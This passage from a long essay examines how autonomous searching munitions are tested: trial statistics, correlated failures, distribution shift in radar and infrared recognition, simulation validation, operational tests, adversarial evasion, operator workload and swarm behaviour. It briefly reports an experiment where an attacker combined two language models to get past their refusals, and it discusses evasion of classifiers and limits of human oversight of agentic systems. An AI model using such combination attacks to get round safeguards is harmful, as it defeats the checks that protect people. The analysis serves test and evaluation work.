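| Confidence before testing that the rate is 0.01% or lower | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The classical formula requires 2,995 trials. Testers need fewer than a third of that number if their prior confidence is strong, and almost twice that number if it is weak. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars, where Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles fell to 69 million with strong prior confidence and rose to 476 million with weak prior confidence.

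The 90 per cent confidence needs a basis. For a car, Zhao and colleagues point to simple backup systems that bring it to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by conventional means. The munition has no equivalent for choosing targets. An assessor could cite the record of similar seekers, if there were many and their results in service were known. Without such evidence, the 90 per cent figure reflects only the engineers' optimism, and the 830 trials prove very little.

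Evidence from an earlier version of the same system also supports less confidence than it seems to. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim for that version. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure that a new version is no worse, the new version must drive another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80 per cent sure, it must drive about 170 million, more than the original needed. This is because the assessor had strong independent grounds for trusting the original but has only a hunch about the new version.

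The test record also needs to distinguish between types of error. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs that record when a classifier failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. They found that such logs can lead assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the logs cautiously. A log of a munition's errors has the same defect if it lumps together tanks it ignored and buses it attacked, even though these errors affect different people.

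### Failures that come together

Every calculation so far is based on the assumption that trials are independent. For worn-out batteries or badly fitted fuzes, this is often close enough to true, since one munition's faulty battery doesn't affect the next munition. But every copy of the software contains the same faults, so if one munition misclassifies a certain kind of bus as a troop carrier, all the others are likely to do so in the same conditions.

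Failures also cluster within a single run. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons. Inputs that cause trouble tend to lie close together, so a system that encounters one may keep encountering others for a while. One error can corrupt the software's internal state and cause more errors. Conditions may also get worse during the run, as when an aircraft flies into a storm.

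Suppose a force carries out n engagements, each with probability p of striking the wrong target, and the correlation between any two is ρ. A correlation of zero means that one failure provides no information about the others, and a correlation of one means that they all fail or none do. The expected number of failures is still np, but the standard deviation, which measures how widely results vary around that number, becomes

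√( n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ).

The part in square brackets comes from the pairs of engagements that can now fail together. With 100 engagements and a failure rate of 1 per cent, the expected number of failures is one. The standard deviation is about 1.0 if the engagements are independent and about 5.5 if the correlation between them is 0.3.

Under one common model of clustering, the beta-binomial, about 91 in 100 such operations would have no wrong strikes, and the other nine would average about 11 each. If failures were independent, the average across all operations would be the same, but only 37 in 100 would have no wrong strikes, and 11 in one operation would almost never happen. The clustered weapon would therefore look excellent in most operations but make many wrong strikes in the few where it failed. The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the true value for a given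 seeker could be lower or higher.

Having different teams write separate versions of a program improves reliability less than one would hope. In an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each. On average a version failed on only 7 inputs in 10,000, but several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so even teams that never speak to each other tend to write programs that fail on the same inputs.

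Trials also provide less evidence when they repeat the same targets. If the testers showed the munition ten vehicles thirty times each, and the correlation between trials of the same vehicle was 0.3, the 300 trials are worth about 31 independent ones. The upper limit on the wrong-target rate is then about 9 per cent instead of 1 per cent. If the munition always responds to a given vehicle in the same way, the trials are worth only ten independent ones, and the limit rises to 26 per cent.

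Salako and Zhao show that doubts about independence can make a perfect record less reassuring than one with a few failures. Scattered failures are some evidence that failures don't come in clusters, whereas an unbroken run of successes may only mean that the tests never reached the conditions in which the software fails repeatedly. Testers can address this by varying the vehicles, days and places as much as possible. With only ten vehicles, they would learn more from adding an eleventh than from repeating tests on the same ten.

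## Test data and simulation as stand-ins for the battlefield

Testers learn much of what they know about a munition's target recognition without flying anything. They run the software on recorded pictures or in a simulation, because it can process thousands of stored pictures in an hour, while finding another vehicle and driving it round a range may take days. How much these tests reveal about an attack depends on how closely the pictures or simulation resemble the place where troops will use the weapon.

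### Scoring a model on held-out pictures

Testers score a model on *held-out* pictures, meaning ones it wasn't trained on. A large network can memorise its training pictures, so a high score on those would not show that it can recognise a tank it hasn't seen. American testers, for example, must keep an independent set of pictures from developers. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook describes setting aside 10 to 30 per cent of the pictures as common practice.

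Testers sort the model's answers into a table called a confusion matrix. The table shows how many tanks the model found, how many it missed, how many civilian vehicles it labelled as tanks and how many it labelled correctly. Testers calculate the wrong-target rate from the last two counts.

Many studies report accuracy, the share of all answers that are right. In a district with 3 tanks and 300 civilian vehicles, software that never labels anything a tank is 99 per cent accurate. The wrong-target rate can mislead too, because engineers can lower it by raising the score a vehicle needs before the software labels it a tank. The munition then attacks fewer civilian vehicles but misses more tanks, so testers should report the wrong-target rate and the rate of missed tanks at the same setting.

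How engineers divide the pictures between training and testing also matters. A radar picture of a lorry looks almost the same as one taken from an angle a few degrees away. If one goes into the training set and the other into the test set, the model can score well by recognising a near copy. Holding out whole vehicles or places for the test is safer. A thermal dataset from Hamburg does this, with training recordings from a harbour and test recordings from a university campus.

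### Three kinds of distribution shift

A held-out score is an average over the pictures in the test. Suppose the civilian vehicles in an area are of several kinds, such as cars, buses and harvesters. The munition's wrong-target rate there is

R = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ,

where each w is one kind's share of the encounters and each e is the rate at which the munition attacks that kind. The test estimates R for the shares and conditions in its own pictures. *Distribution shift* is a difference between those and the ones met in use, and it can affect the sum in three ways.

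New backgrounds, weather or viewing angles change the error rates. A munition that never attacks buses on a dry road might attack one in fifty of those standing among wet trees.

The test does not estimate how the system will perform on kinds of objects that were missing from the test data. If no test picture showed a burnt-out minibus, for example, the score contains no information about how the system will classify one.

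If the mix of vehicles changes, the shares change too, even if every error rate stays the same. At harvest time, for example, half the vehicles in the fields and lanes may be harvesters, compared with one in 20 in the test. Testers who know the new mix can reweight their results, as they can for trials at dusk, but reweighting doesn't help with fog if none of the test pictures showed it. An enemy can cause any of these shifts on purpose.

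Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds detailed pictures of the ground from radar echoes, is especially prone to distribution shift. According to the survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), SAR pictures change a great deal with the sensor, resolution and viewing angle, but traditional recognition methods assume that all the data come from one distribution.

### How far the scores fall

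For decades, researchers tested radar recognition on MSTAR, an American set of radar pictures taken in the 1990s of ten military vehicles. Modern neural networks identify about 99 per cent of them correctly. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, built a harder test at China's National University of Defense Technology. They used radar on drones to picture 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of place, then compared ten recognition models. The table shows the best accuracy any model reached for each kind of difference between the training and test pictures.

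| Difference between training and test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (pictures divided at random) | 96.4% |
| Different radar band | 89.2% |
| Different polarisation of the radar waves | 84.6% |
| Steeper viewing angles | 43.1% |
| More cluttered scenes | 33.6% |
| Other sides of the vehicle | 29.0% |

The model with the best ordinary score, 96.4 per cent, scored only 19.5 per cent in the cluttered scenes and came fifth of the ten. A buyer who relied on the ordinary score would have passed over four models that performed better in new places.

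These figures are not the rates at which a weapon would attack the wrong target, because naming one of 40 types is much harder than telling a tank from everything else. Random guessing would be right only 2.5 per cent of the time. Confusing two makes of lorry would do no harm if the munition attacks neither. The results do show that accuracy can collapse on other data even when the held-out score is high.

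Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, looked for the cause. A network trained on two simple scenes identified 96.8 per cent of held-out pictures from those scenes, but only 22.8 per cent of pictures from a factory, a town and a wood. Shaya then blanked out the vehicles and trained the network on the backgrounds alone. It still identified the right vehicle 75.6 per cent of the time in the familiar scenes, but only 6.9 per cent of the time in the new ones.

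The background was therefore misleading the network in new places. Blanking out most of it raised accuracy there from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent, which is still very poor, so most of the loss must have other causes. For example, trees and buildings can hide part of a vehicle or add echoes of their own.

On MSTAR, too, a network given only a thin frame of ground around each picture identified the right military vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time. Researchers warned about this as early as 2004, yet Liu and colleagues found that more than half of studies in the field still used MSTAR. Shaya found that a larger model, trained beforehand on about 180,000 radar pictures, relied on the background even more, although its ordinary scores were about the same.

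Infrared seekers have a similar problem. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained a vehicle detector at the Dutch research organisation TNO on infrared pictures from three drone datasets. They measured its mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more vehicles, raises fewer false alarms and marks positions more accurately. The detector scored 63.3 on held-out pictures from the same datasets, 50.8 on another, similar dataset and 25.6 on one filmed from a much lower altitude.

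Part of that fall could be because the new pictures were harder. A fairer comparison keeps the same test pictures but adds real infrared pictures from the new dataset to the training data. The scores then rose to 67.5 and 52.3, so unfamiliarity had lowered them by about 17 points on the similar dataset and 27 on the very different one.

Even a change of camera can make a detector perform worse. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, used recordings of the same drone flights by two thermal cameras. A detector trained on the first camera's images did almost as well on the second camera's images as one trained on the second camera's. But a detector trained on the second camera's images scored 46 on the first camera's, compared with 69 for one trained on the first camera's. A programme that changes the supplier of its seeker's camera can't assume that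 earlier test results still apply.

Lenhard and colleagues also broke their results down by condition, which a commander would find more useful than a single score. One detector missed 12 per cent of drones against water, 22 per cent against the sky and 68 per cent against urban backgrounds. It missed 38 per cent when the drone's temperature stood out from its surroundings and 65 per cent when the two temperatures were close. A programme could report wrong attacks, which are a different error from missed targets, in the same way.

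### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An ordinary classifier has to choose one of the labels it knows, so a munition needs a separate check to recognise objects as unfamiliar and hold its fire. Shaya trained networks on 30 types of vehicle at two viewing angles, 15° and 60°, and on ten other types at 15° only. When shown the ten types at 60°, the networks identified them correctly 9 per cent of the time. In 89.5 per cent of cases, they mistook them for one of the 30 types they had seen at that angle.

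Oddly, the networks did better, at 22.4 per cent, when they had no training pictures of any type at 60°. Shaya suggests that networks learn to treat a steep viewing angle as evidence for the types they have seen from that angle. This could be dangerous in a weapon. If engineers photographed tanks from every angle but buses only from the roadside, the software might be more likely to label a bus a tank when viewing it from above.

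An *out-of-distribution detector* is a separate check for unfamiliar inputs. It may measure how far the network's internal summary of a picture lies from those of the training pictures, or how much higher the network scores one label than the rest. Engineers then set a threshold for what counts as unfamiliar. If it is too strict, the munition ignores real tanks, and if it is too loose, unfamiliar objects pass as familiar.

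In 2018 Shiyu Liang and colleagues reported that their detector, ODIN, wrongly accepted 4.3 per cent of unfamiliar pictures as familiar while rejecting 5 per cent of familiar ones. An older method wrongly accepted 34.7 per cent at the same rejection rate. But the test used small everyday photographs, and the unfamiliar ones came from a different public collection. Comparable public figures for military seekers are hard to find.

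Such figures depend heavily on which unfamiliar pictures are used. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses several kinds, including radar pictures of known military vehicles from a higher angle, photographs of ordinary objects and random noise. Noise looks nothing like a vehicle, so a detector that rejects it may still fail to flag a bulldozer, or a known vehicle seen from a new angle, as unfamiliar.

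A detector with a low overall error rate can also miss many of the vehicles that the munition would attack. Suppose a munition meets 100 unfamiliar vehicles, 20 of which look enough like tanks for it to attack them, and its detector fails to flag 10 of the 100 as unfamiliar. If the misses are spread evenly, the munition attacks two of the 20. But if the classifier mistakes a vehicle for a tank, the detector may well mistake it for something familiar too. In the worst case, all 10 misses are among the 20, and the munition attacks 10 vehicles. Testers therefore need to measure the classifier and detector together.

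Some unfamiliar conditions are easier to detect. A weapon can usually determine its viewing angle, so Shaya proposes comparing that angle with the nearest one in the library for each type of vehicle and sending the picture to a human analyst if the gap is large. A munition without an analyst could hold its fire. Similar checks could cover time of day and air temperature. This kind of check is as easy to verify as a limit on area or time, but it would not detect a new kind of vehicle seen from a familiar angle.

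### Synthetic data

Engineers who lack real pictures of a place can use *synthetic data*, which are examples made by a simulation, by an image generator or by altering real pictures. Eker and colleagues trained image generators to turn colour photographs into artificial infrared pictures, then used them to convert colour photographs from the two new datasets. They added the artificial pictures to the detector's training set and tested the detector only on real infrared pictures.

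| Added training pictures | Score on similar dataset | Score on very different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Colour photographs turned grey | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| Artificial infrared (best result) | 60.1 | 40.6 |
| Both (best result) | 62.4 | 41.6 |
| Real infrared | 67.5 | 52.3 |

The best mixtures recovered 60 to 70 per cent of the performance lost to unfamiliarity. On the similar dataset, plain grey photographs did nearly as well as artificial infrared, so most of the benefit there came simply from showing the detector the new places. One generator made the detector worse because it sometimes moved the vehicles, so the labels marked empty road. No generator can determine from a colour photograph whether an engine has been running, although a hot engine may be the brightest thing in an infrared picture.

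Synthetic data carry a greater risk in testing than in training. According to the Department of Defense's AI guidebook, a model trained on synthetic data will work in the real world only if those data share the relevant patterns with real data, and engineers typically don't know in advance which patterns matter. If one generator makes both the training and test pictures, a model can score very well by relying on a quirk of the generator. Testing on real pictures, as the Dutch team did, exposes that reliance.

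### What a simulation contains

A simulation of the searching munition needs terrain, weather and vehicles, including their shapes and temperatures. It also needs a model of how the munition flies and how its seeker turns a scene into a picture. In the most realistic simulations, the munition's actual software runs in real time and receives artificial pictures in place of the seeker's. The AI guidebook warns that a simulation that uses anything other than the real software on its intended processor may miss important failures. Small timing errors can also make the simulated munition behave differently from the real one.

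The advantage of simulation is the number of cases it can cover. Fifty vehicles seen from 36 directions, against 20 backgrounds, in ten kinds of weather and at ten times of day, make 3.6 million scenes. Simulations can also include scenes that nobody could responsibly stage, such as a live munition searching above a column of refugees.

Testers then have to show that the simulation is good enough. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) recommends a nine-step process. Testers first write down what they will use the simulation for, what it must predict, which conditions affect the result and how closely it must match real results. They estimate how much data they need, then alternate between running live tests and correcting the simulation. At the end they check the code, compare the predictions statistically with real results and decide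 whether the simulation is acceptable. Officials accredit it only for the stated use, so accreditation for simulating the munition's flight path does not cover simulating its choice of targets.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) adds binding rules for operational tests. One forbids testers to validate a simulation with the data engineers used to build it. Another requires them to work out in advance how many live trials they need to compare with the simulation's results.

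The number of live trials matters because a few trials can fail to reveal a large error in a simulation. Suppose the simulation predicts that the munition attacks 1 per cent of buses at dusk, and the true rate is 5 per cent. In 20 live encounters with buses, there is about a 36 per cent chance that the munition would attack none, and the testers would then find no conflict with the simulation, even though it predicted only a fifth of the true rate.

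### Where validation runs out

Simulation is most attractive for conditions that testers can't try live, but for those conditions they have no live results to check it against. The AI guidebook says that the available methods can't validate a simulation in conditions without live data where the system's behaviour may be highly nonlinear. Neural networks often behave in highly nonlinear ways.

If testers fly the munition over a desert at noon and the simulation predicts the results well, they have good evidence that the simulation is accurate in those conditions. They may then simulate a wet orchard at dusk and find one wrong attack in 10,000 encounters. To believe that figure, they must assume that the simulated leaves, mud and low sun reproduce everything the network responds to. The radar networks responded to patterns in the ground that nobody had meant them to use, and a programmer who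 didn't know about those patterns would have had no reason to simulate them. Only live trials in orchards, which the simulation was supposed to replace, could show whether something similar is missing.

The Department of Defense's manual distinguishes random uncertainty, which shrinks as testers collect more samples, from systematic error, which does not. If a simulation models an orchard badly, running a million encounters in it will make the result very precise but won't correct the error.

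The manual offers some partial remedies. Testers can use physical laws to extend results to new conditions, which works well for the munition's flight in thin mountain air. They can validate the parts separately, for instance by pointing the seeker's camera at objects of known temperature in a laboratory. They can also compare a simple simulation with a more detailed one. But no physical law predicts which label a network will give a half-hidden bus, and testers still need real-world data to check even the most detailed simulation.

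Where live data are missing, the manual requires testers to discuss the results "in the context of limitations" and says the gap may prevent accreditation, which leaves room for judgment. For programmes it oversees, the independent test office can also waive the rule that officials must accredit a simulation before its results count.

### Finding faults and mapping limits

Simulation can still show engineers where to look for mistakes, even if its error rate can't be trusted. If the simulated munition attacks a bus in an orchard, they can park a real bus in an orchard and see whether the seeker makes the same mistake. A simulation that exposes 50 such mistakes can help them make a weapon much safer, even if 20 turn out to be artefacts of the simulation. Finding no mistakes is much weaker evidence about the weapon than finding some, because the simulation may lack whatever causes them.

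Live trials have the same weakness to a lesser degree, because a test range is also a stand-in for the battlefield and is usually less cluttered. A careful simulation of a market town may resemble the town more closely than six hired vans on an empty desert track do. It is therefore inconsistent to reject every simulated result but accept 300 trials on one range.

Simulation can also show where performance drops. Testers can vary the light, the viewing angle and the amount of foliage in small steps, then fit a simple statistical model, called a metamodel, to the results. The metamodel estimates performance between the simulated points and shows which conditions affect it most, so testers can use their few live trials on those conditions. It can be roughly right about how performance varies across conditions even if all its error rates are too low.

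For example, a simulation might show that wrong attacks rise sharply once leaves hide more than a third of a vehicle. Testers could then run 50 live trials with partly hidden vehicles. If the real munition also makes such mistakes in those trials, officials can exclude orchards and woods from its approved conditions of use. A commander planning an attack on a village among orchards would learn much more from that restriction than from a simulated error rate of one in 10,000.

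## Operational tests with crews, opponents and groups of weapons

Operational tests include a crew using the munition and an opponent trying to defeat it. Tests with pictures, simulations and instrumented ranges mostly examine the munition's seeker without either.

### From plan to report

The Department of Defense's 2024 manual on AI-enabled systems takes much of its procedure from a more general department instruction, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). Together they describe how an operational test of the searching munition would run.

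A working group of testers and programme staff derives the missions from the military's concept for using the weapon and from lists of tasks that units must be able to do. One mission might be to stop an armoured column on a road past a village, and another to find tanks scattered across farmland. If no mission includes a village, the test will provide no evidence about villages. The written plan must explain which data the testers need and why, and how the test's limitations will affect its conclusions. The manual also requires planners to look for conditions that could cause the system to perform outside expectations, and to give those test cases priority.

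In the main test, the manufacturer's staff may help the crew only as much as they would in real operations, so the engineer who wrote the software can't tell the operator which warnings to ignore. An opposing force plays the enemy, using decoys and jamming based on the latest intelligence. Testers can't send a live munition over occupied cars, so they might use inert warheads and empty vehicles, or carry the seeker on an aircraft and record what the munition would have attacked.

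The manual calls for data on how often the system does its task correctly, how often it does something unintended and how quickly it responds. To calculate a wrong-target rate, testers also need to count the civilian vehicles that the munition encountered but did not attack. If they record only the strikes, they could report "no wrong attacks" without knowing whether the munition passed 200 civilian vehicles or two. For that count, they would need a tracker on every vehicle and a recording of the seeker's data. Under the instruction, a test that lacks required data is incomplete unless the independent test office waives the requirement, but this rule covers the count of civilian vehicles only if the test plan required it.

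The service's test agency then reports on the test conditions, limitations, data and recommendations. It sends the report to the head of the service, the programme manager and, if the independent test office oversees the programme, that office. The instruction does not list the commanders who will use the weapon among the recipients, so somebody has to pass the findings on to them.

This realism limits the number of trials. If the munition completes all 12 missions in a test, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that it would fail in no more than 22 per cent of such missions. They may record many more encounters with civilian vehicles, but encounters in the same mission are not independent because they share weather, crew and enemy.

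Some weapons may get less testing than this. The "middle tier of acquisition" is a fast track for prototypes and rapid fielding. As of February 2026, the independent test office oversaw just 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on it, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). An audit by GAO (2026), the watchdog agency of the US Congress, reports that the office's staff feared the services could use this track to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the staff also told the auditors that job cuts had left gaps in expertise in fields such as electronic warfare. Experts in that field are the people who would notice that a test's jamming was too weak.

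### Why an opponent breaks the statistics

A confidence limit from past trials applies to future encounters only if the mix of conditions is similar. The munition's performance doesn't affect how often it rains, but an enemy who discovers a weakness will try to create the conditions that expose it as often as possible.

Suppose a munition attacks one in 1,000 ordinary civilian vehicles, but one in five of those carrying a load that resembles a turret. If 1 per cent of civilian vehicles carry such a load, the munition attacks about 0.3 per cent of them overall, and has a 41 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a wrong attack. An enemy then arranges for half the vehicles in the area to carry such loads, either to make the munition hit civilians or to make its users waste munitions. With the same software, the rate of wrong attacks rises to about 10 per cent. In 40 encounters, spread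 over several munitions, the expected number of wrong attacks rises from about 0.1 to 4.

Against such an enemy, the average means little, so the commander needs a limit for the worst condition. If testers divide 300 clean trials equally among ten conditions, the limit for the worst one is 9.5 per cent, as it was for the 30 trials at dusk. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take 2,990 clean trials in total. If the enemy invents an eleventh condition, the trials set no limit on the rate there.

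The American Excalibur artillery shell, which steers by satellite navigation, shows how fast a weapon's performance can change. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the shell had an efficiency rate of 70 per cent when Ukraine first used it, but only 6 per cent six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. If analysts had observed 700 hits in the first 1,000 shots, the usual formula would have put the true rate between 67 and 73 per cent. That estimate would have been good for the first weeks but far too high once the jamming had changed.

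Changing an object's appearance can have similarly large effects on software that recognises objects. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and their target classifier mistook it for a different sign in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car. In 2019 Simen Thys and colleagues added a pattern to pictures of people, and a detector found only about a quarter of the people it had found without the pattern. A patch of random noise had much less effect, so covering part of the person explains little of the drop.

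Both teams designed their patterns with full access to the network. An enemy usually lacks that access but might get it by recovering an unexploded munition. Newer networks may also resist these particular patterns. But some tricks need no knowledge of the software. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a US military research project in which engineers spent six days training a system to detect marines. On the seventh day, eight marines tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. This is an anecdote about one early system, but it suggests that six days of observing marines walk normally revealed little about how people would try to evade detection.

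The marines caused missed targets, whereas the commander is worried about attacks on the wrong ones. But if the enemy disguises its tanks, engineers may lower the score a target needs before the weapon attacks, so that the weapon can find the tanks again. This puts more civilian vehicles at risk, even if the enemy never tried to endanger them.

The manual requires live-fire tests to include *evasion*, which means deceiving an AI system into producing inaccurate results. A useful test would give the opposing force time to learn from each attempt, and would record how long it took to find a weakness, what people and materials it needed to exploit it, and how far performance fell. A finding such as "six soldiers with materials from a hardware shop took three days to raise the wrong-target rate to 12 per cent" is far more informative than an average over all attempts. It still doesn't show how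 much further a cleverer enemy could degrade performance, and the opposing force in a test is also restricted in what it can do, for example in jamming near civilian aircraft.

The instruction also provides for follow-on tests when new threats appear, and calls for more frequent ones for AI-enabled systems. Fast-track programmes are among the exceptions.

### People and machine as one unit

The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems points out that removing the operator from continuous control moves responsibility for safety from the user to designers, developers and testers. The crew still affects the result, but its influence ends at launch if nobody can recall the munition. Testers therefore need to check whether ordinary crews choose the right area, time limit and target type under pressure. They also need to check whether the operator of a supervised weapon can stop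 a wrong attack in time.

Suppose the software of a supervised munition chooses to attack 2 per cent of the civilian vehicles it encounters, and an operator with time to look stops four out of five of those attacks. The combined wrong-target rate is then 0.4 per cent. The operator needs eight seconds to check a target and has 16 seconds before it is too late to stop the attack, so there is time to check two targets. If four munitions choose targets at the same moment, two attacks go unchecked and the combined rate rises to 1.2 per cent. With ten munitions it is about 1.7 per cent, close to the 2 per cent expected with no operator. A test with one operator and one munition would not show this increase.

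*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how people supervise automation. More automation improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but people recover less well when it fails. Those who only monitor a system notice failures later and need time to work out what is happening. In studies of remote supervision, the time available was one of the best predictors of whether people took over successfully, and it often mattered more than experience. Testers therefore shouldn't assume that an experienced crew can make up for a short warning.

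Measuring how often operators catch mistakes is difficult because good software makes few. If the software makes six mistakes during a test and the operator catches five, the true catch rate could be from 36 to over 99 per cent. Testers can insert artificial mistakes to get more data. But an operator who sees a mistake every few minutes will probably watch more carefully than one who hasn't seen any for a month, so the test is likely to overestimate how often operators catch mistakes in service.

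Repeated launches by the same crew, like repeated trials on the same vehicle, provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If four crews make 60 launches each, and the correlation between launches by the same crew is 0.1, the 240 launches provide only about as much evidence as 35 independent launches. The results will also look too good if a unit sent its best people.

The manual requires testers to evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it, and whether their instructions are good enough. It also requires a measure of workload, but defines this as how much work the system can handle rather than the strain on its crew. Elsewhere it calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. According to the guidebook, the department's measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature. A statement that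 crews "worked well" with the munition therefore means little unless it also says how many munitions there were, how much time the crews had and which mistakes they missed.

### Behaviour that appears only in a group

Launching more munitions can increase the danger to civilians even if the munitions never communicate. Suppose each munition can strike once and attacks 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles it encounters. The area contains three tanks and the 40 civilian vehicles. A single munition might pass five civilian vehicles before it finds a tank, with about a 5 per cent chance of attacking one of them. If eight munitions search the area and three destroy the tanks, the other five keep searching. Each of them may pass all 40 civilian vehicles, with about a 33 per cent chance of a wrong attack. On average, those five would make between one and two wrong attacks, with the same wrong-target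 rate per encounter as before.

Communication between the munitions could prevent this if they shut down once the tanks are gone, but it can also create new errors. Engineers might program each munition to give a vehicle a higher score when a neighbour reports it as a tank. If one munition mistakes a bus for a tank, its report raises the second munition's score, and the second munition's report raises the third's. The group then has three reports of a tank that all come from one mistake, even though each munition could pass every test when tested alone.

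The manual calls this *emergent behaviour*, meaning unexpected behaviour that arises from the interaction of simple parts and that nobody explicitly programmed. Testers must document it when they see it. In a very different field, an experiment cited by Richard and colleagues shows that test results for the parts can be a very poor guide to the whole. Two language models each complied with harmful requests less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone, but an attacker who used them in combination succeeded 43 per cent of the time. The attacker combined the models deliberately, so the figure doesn't show how often ordinary groups fail.

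The number of cases to test also grows quickly with the number of munitions. Eight munitions that can all communicate with each other have 28 links. If each link can either work or fail, there are 2²⁸ possible patterns, or about 268 million. Fifty munitions have 1,225 links and 2¹²²⁵ possible patterns, which is far too many to list or test.

Designed tests can greatly reduce this number. For 28 links, eight well-chosen patterns are enough to try every pair of links in all four combinations of working and failed. As in other designed experiments, this relies on the assumption that combinations of three or more failed or working links have no special effect. Richard and colleagues warn that nobody has validated that assumption for groups of AI agents.

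Groups of weapons may behave differently when testers repeat the same mission. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating AI agents. For seven of them, the reported effects were smaller than the normal variation between runs. Before testers conclude that a new coordination method reduces wrong attacks, they need to repeat identical missions and measure how much the results vary by chance.

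### Eight assumptions behind existing tests

Richard and colleagues' paper is mainly about software for military headquarters rather than munitions. Such software may use *agentic AI*, which pursues a goal over many steps, chooses its own sources and tools, remembers earlier work and delegates tasks to other agents. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched one such project, Agent Network, to scan intelligence and present commanders with options, and promised to test it rigorously.

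The researchers extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions about the system that the practices depend on. They argue that agentic AI weakens all eight. The right-hand column below applies the same assumptions to the searching munition.

| Assumption | Does it hold for the munition? |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide the system's behaviour into classes and sample them | Mostly, because it has few possible actions |
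| Testers can specify the inputs | Only roughly, because scenes vary endlessly |
| The set of connected systems is fixed | Yes for one munition, less so for a network |
| Repeated trials are independent results of a stable process | Partly, because copies share the same faults |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Yes for fixed software, but the enemy can change |
| The objective stays fixed | Yes |
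| Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Often not, in a group |
| An operator can supervise the system | Only with a working link and enough time |

One of their scenarios shows how the first assumption can fail in a headquarters. Software proposes to move a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes to move the unit protecting the main attack, an hour before that attack begins. A tester who treats both as the same action, "reassign a unit", might test only the harmless one.

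The argument applies poorly to a single munition with fixed software. Richard and colleagues explicitly exclude classical machine learning, and a seeker that labels vehicles does not set its own goals or recruit helpers. The argument applies much better to software that assigns targets to many drones, shares their reports and changes the plan during the attack. With such software, the tested configuration may no longer exist when the weapons strike.

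Richard and colleagues inferred these weaknesses from descriptions of the tests and of agentic systems, and ran no experiments. They used public documents and a dozen interviews with people they knew, so secret programmes may have solved some of the problems. The paper is therefore more useful as a checklist than as proof that any particular test is inadequate.

They conclude that the documented methods can't support a broad claim about how such a system will behave. If methods for narrower claims mature, testers could show that the software works in a limited role and setting, that they can recognise an unsafe sequence of steps even when the final answer looks acceptable, that fixed rules block certain actions, and that results vary between runs by no more than a stated amount.

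A narrow claim about munitions might be that groups of up to eight, running a particular software version, attack at most 1 per cent of civilian vehicles in open country by day when nobody is jamming them. That would be more useful to a commander than a certificate that the munitions passed operational testing, because it makes clear that the commander needs other evidence for an attack at night or with 20 munitions.

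Richard and colleagues mostly do not assess human supervision, which they call the largest gap. They write that until testers have criteria for awareness, workload and time to intervene, promises of human oversight rest on an operator's presence rather than on evidence that the operator can do the job.

### A difference in kind or in degree

A supporter of autonomous weapons can reply that nobody has ever tested any weapon against every countermeasure. Pilots drop flares to distract heat-seeking missiles, and armies built dummy tanks long before neural networks existed. Excalibur's problems did not come from autonomous targeting, since people chose where to aim it. Older missiles have also switched targets. In May 1982, during the Falklands War, British warships decoyed two Argentine Exocet missiles with chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material. The missiles then hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*,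 a merchant ship carrying military supplies, and 12 people died.

This reply is right about exhaustive testing. If armed forces had to test every countermeasure, they could never field a guided weapon, and they might have to rely on less accurate ones. A single autonomous munition seems to differ from older guided weapons in degree. The Exocet briefly searched a patch of sea for a ship. The searching munition may spend an hour looking for a tank among dozens of vehicles, which gives an enemy many more opportunities to mislead it and puts more civilians at risk if the enemy succeeds.

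Part of the difference comes from neural networks rather than autonomy. Engineers know that a heat-seeking missile follows heat, so they can list other hot objects and test it against them. They often don't know which features a neural network uses, so they can't make a similar list. A drone whose operator approves every target may have the same opaque network, while the autonomous Harpy looks for radar signals that engineers can describe. Autonomy removes the person who might notice that the weapon has mistaken a bus with a strange load for a tank.

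Testing groups of weapons that share information and reassign targets is closer to a different kind of problem from testing an earlier missile such as the Exocet. Exocet testers couldn't try every decoy, but they knew what they were testing, and testers of a changing network may not. In either case, a commander can't apply a wrong-target rate measured in trials without an opponent to an attack on an enemy who has had six weeks to study the weapon.

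## Software changes, retesting and legal review

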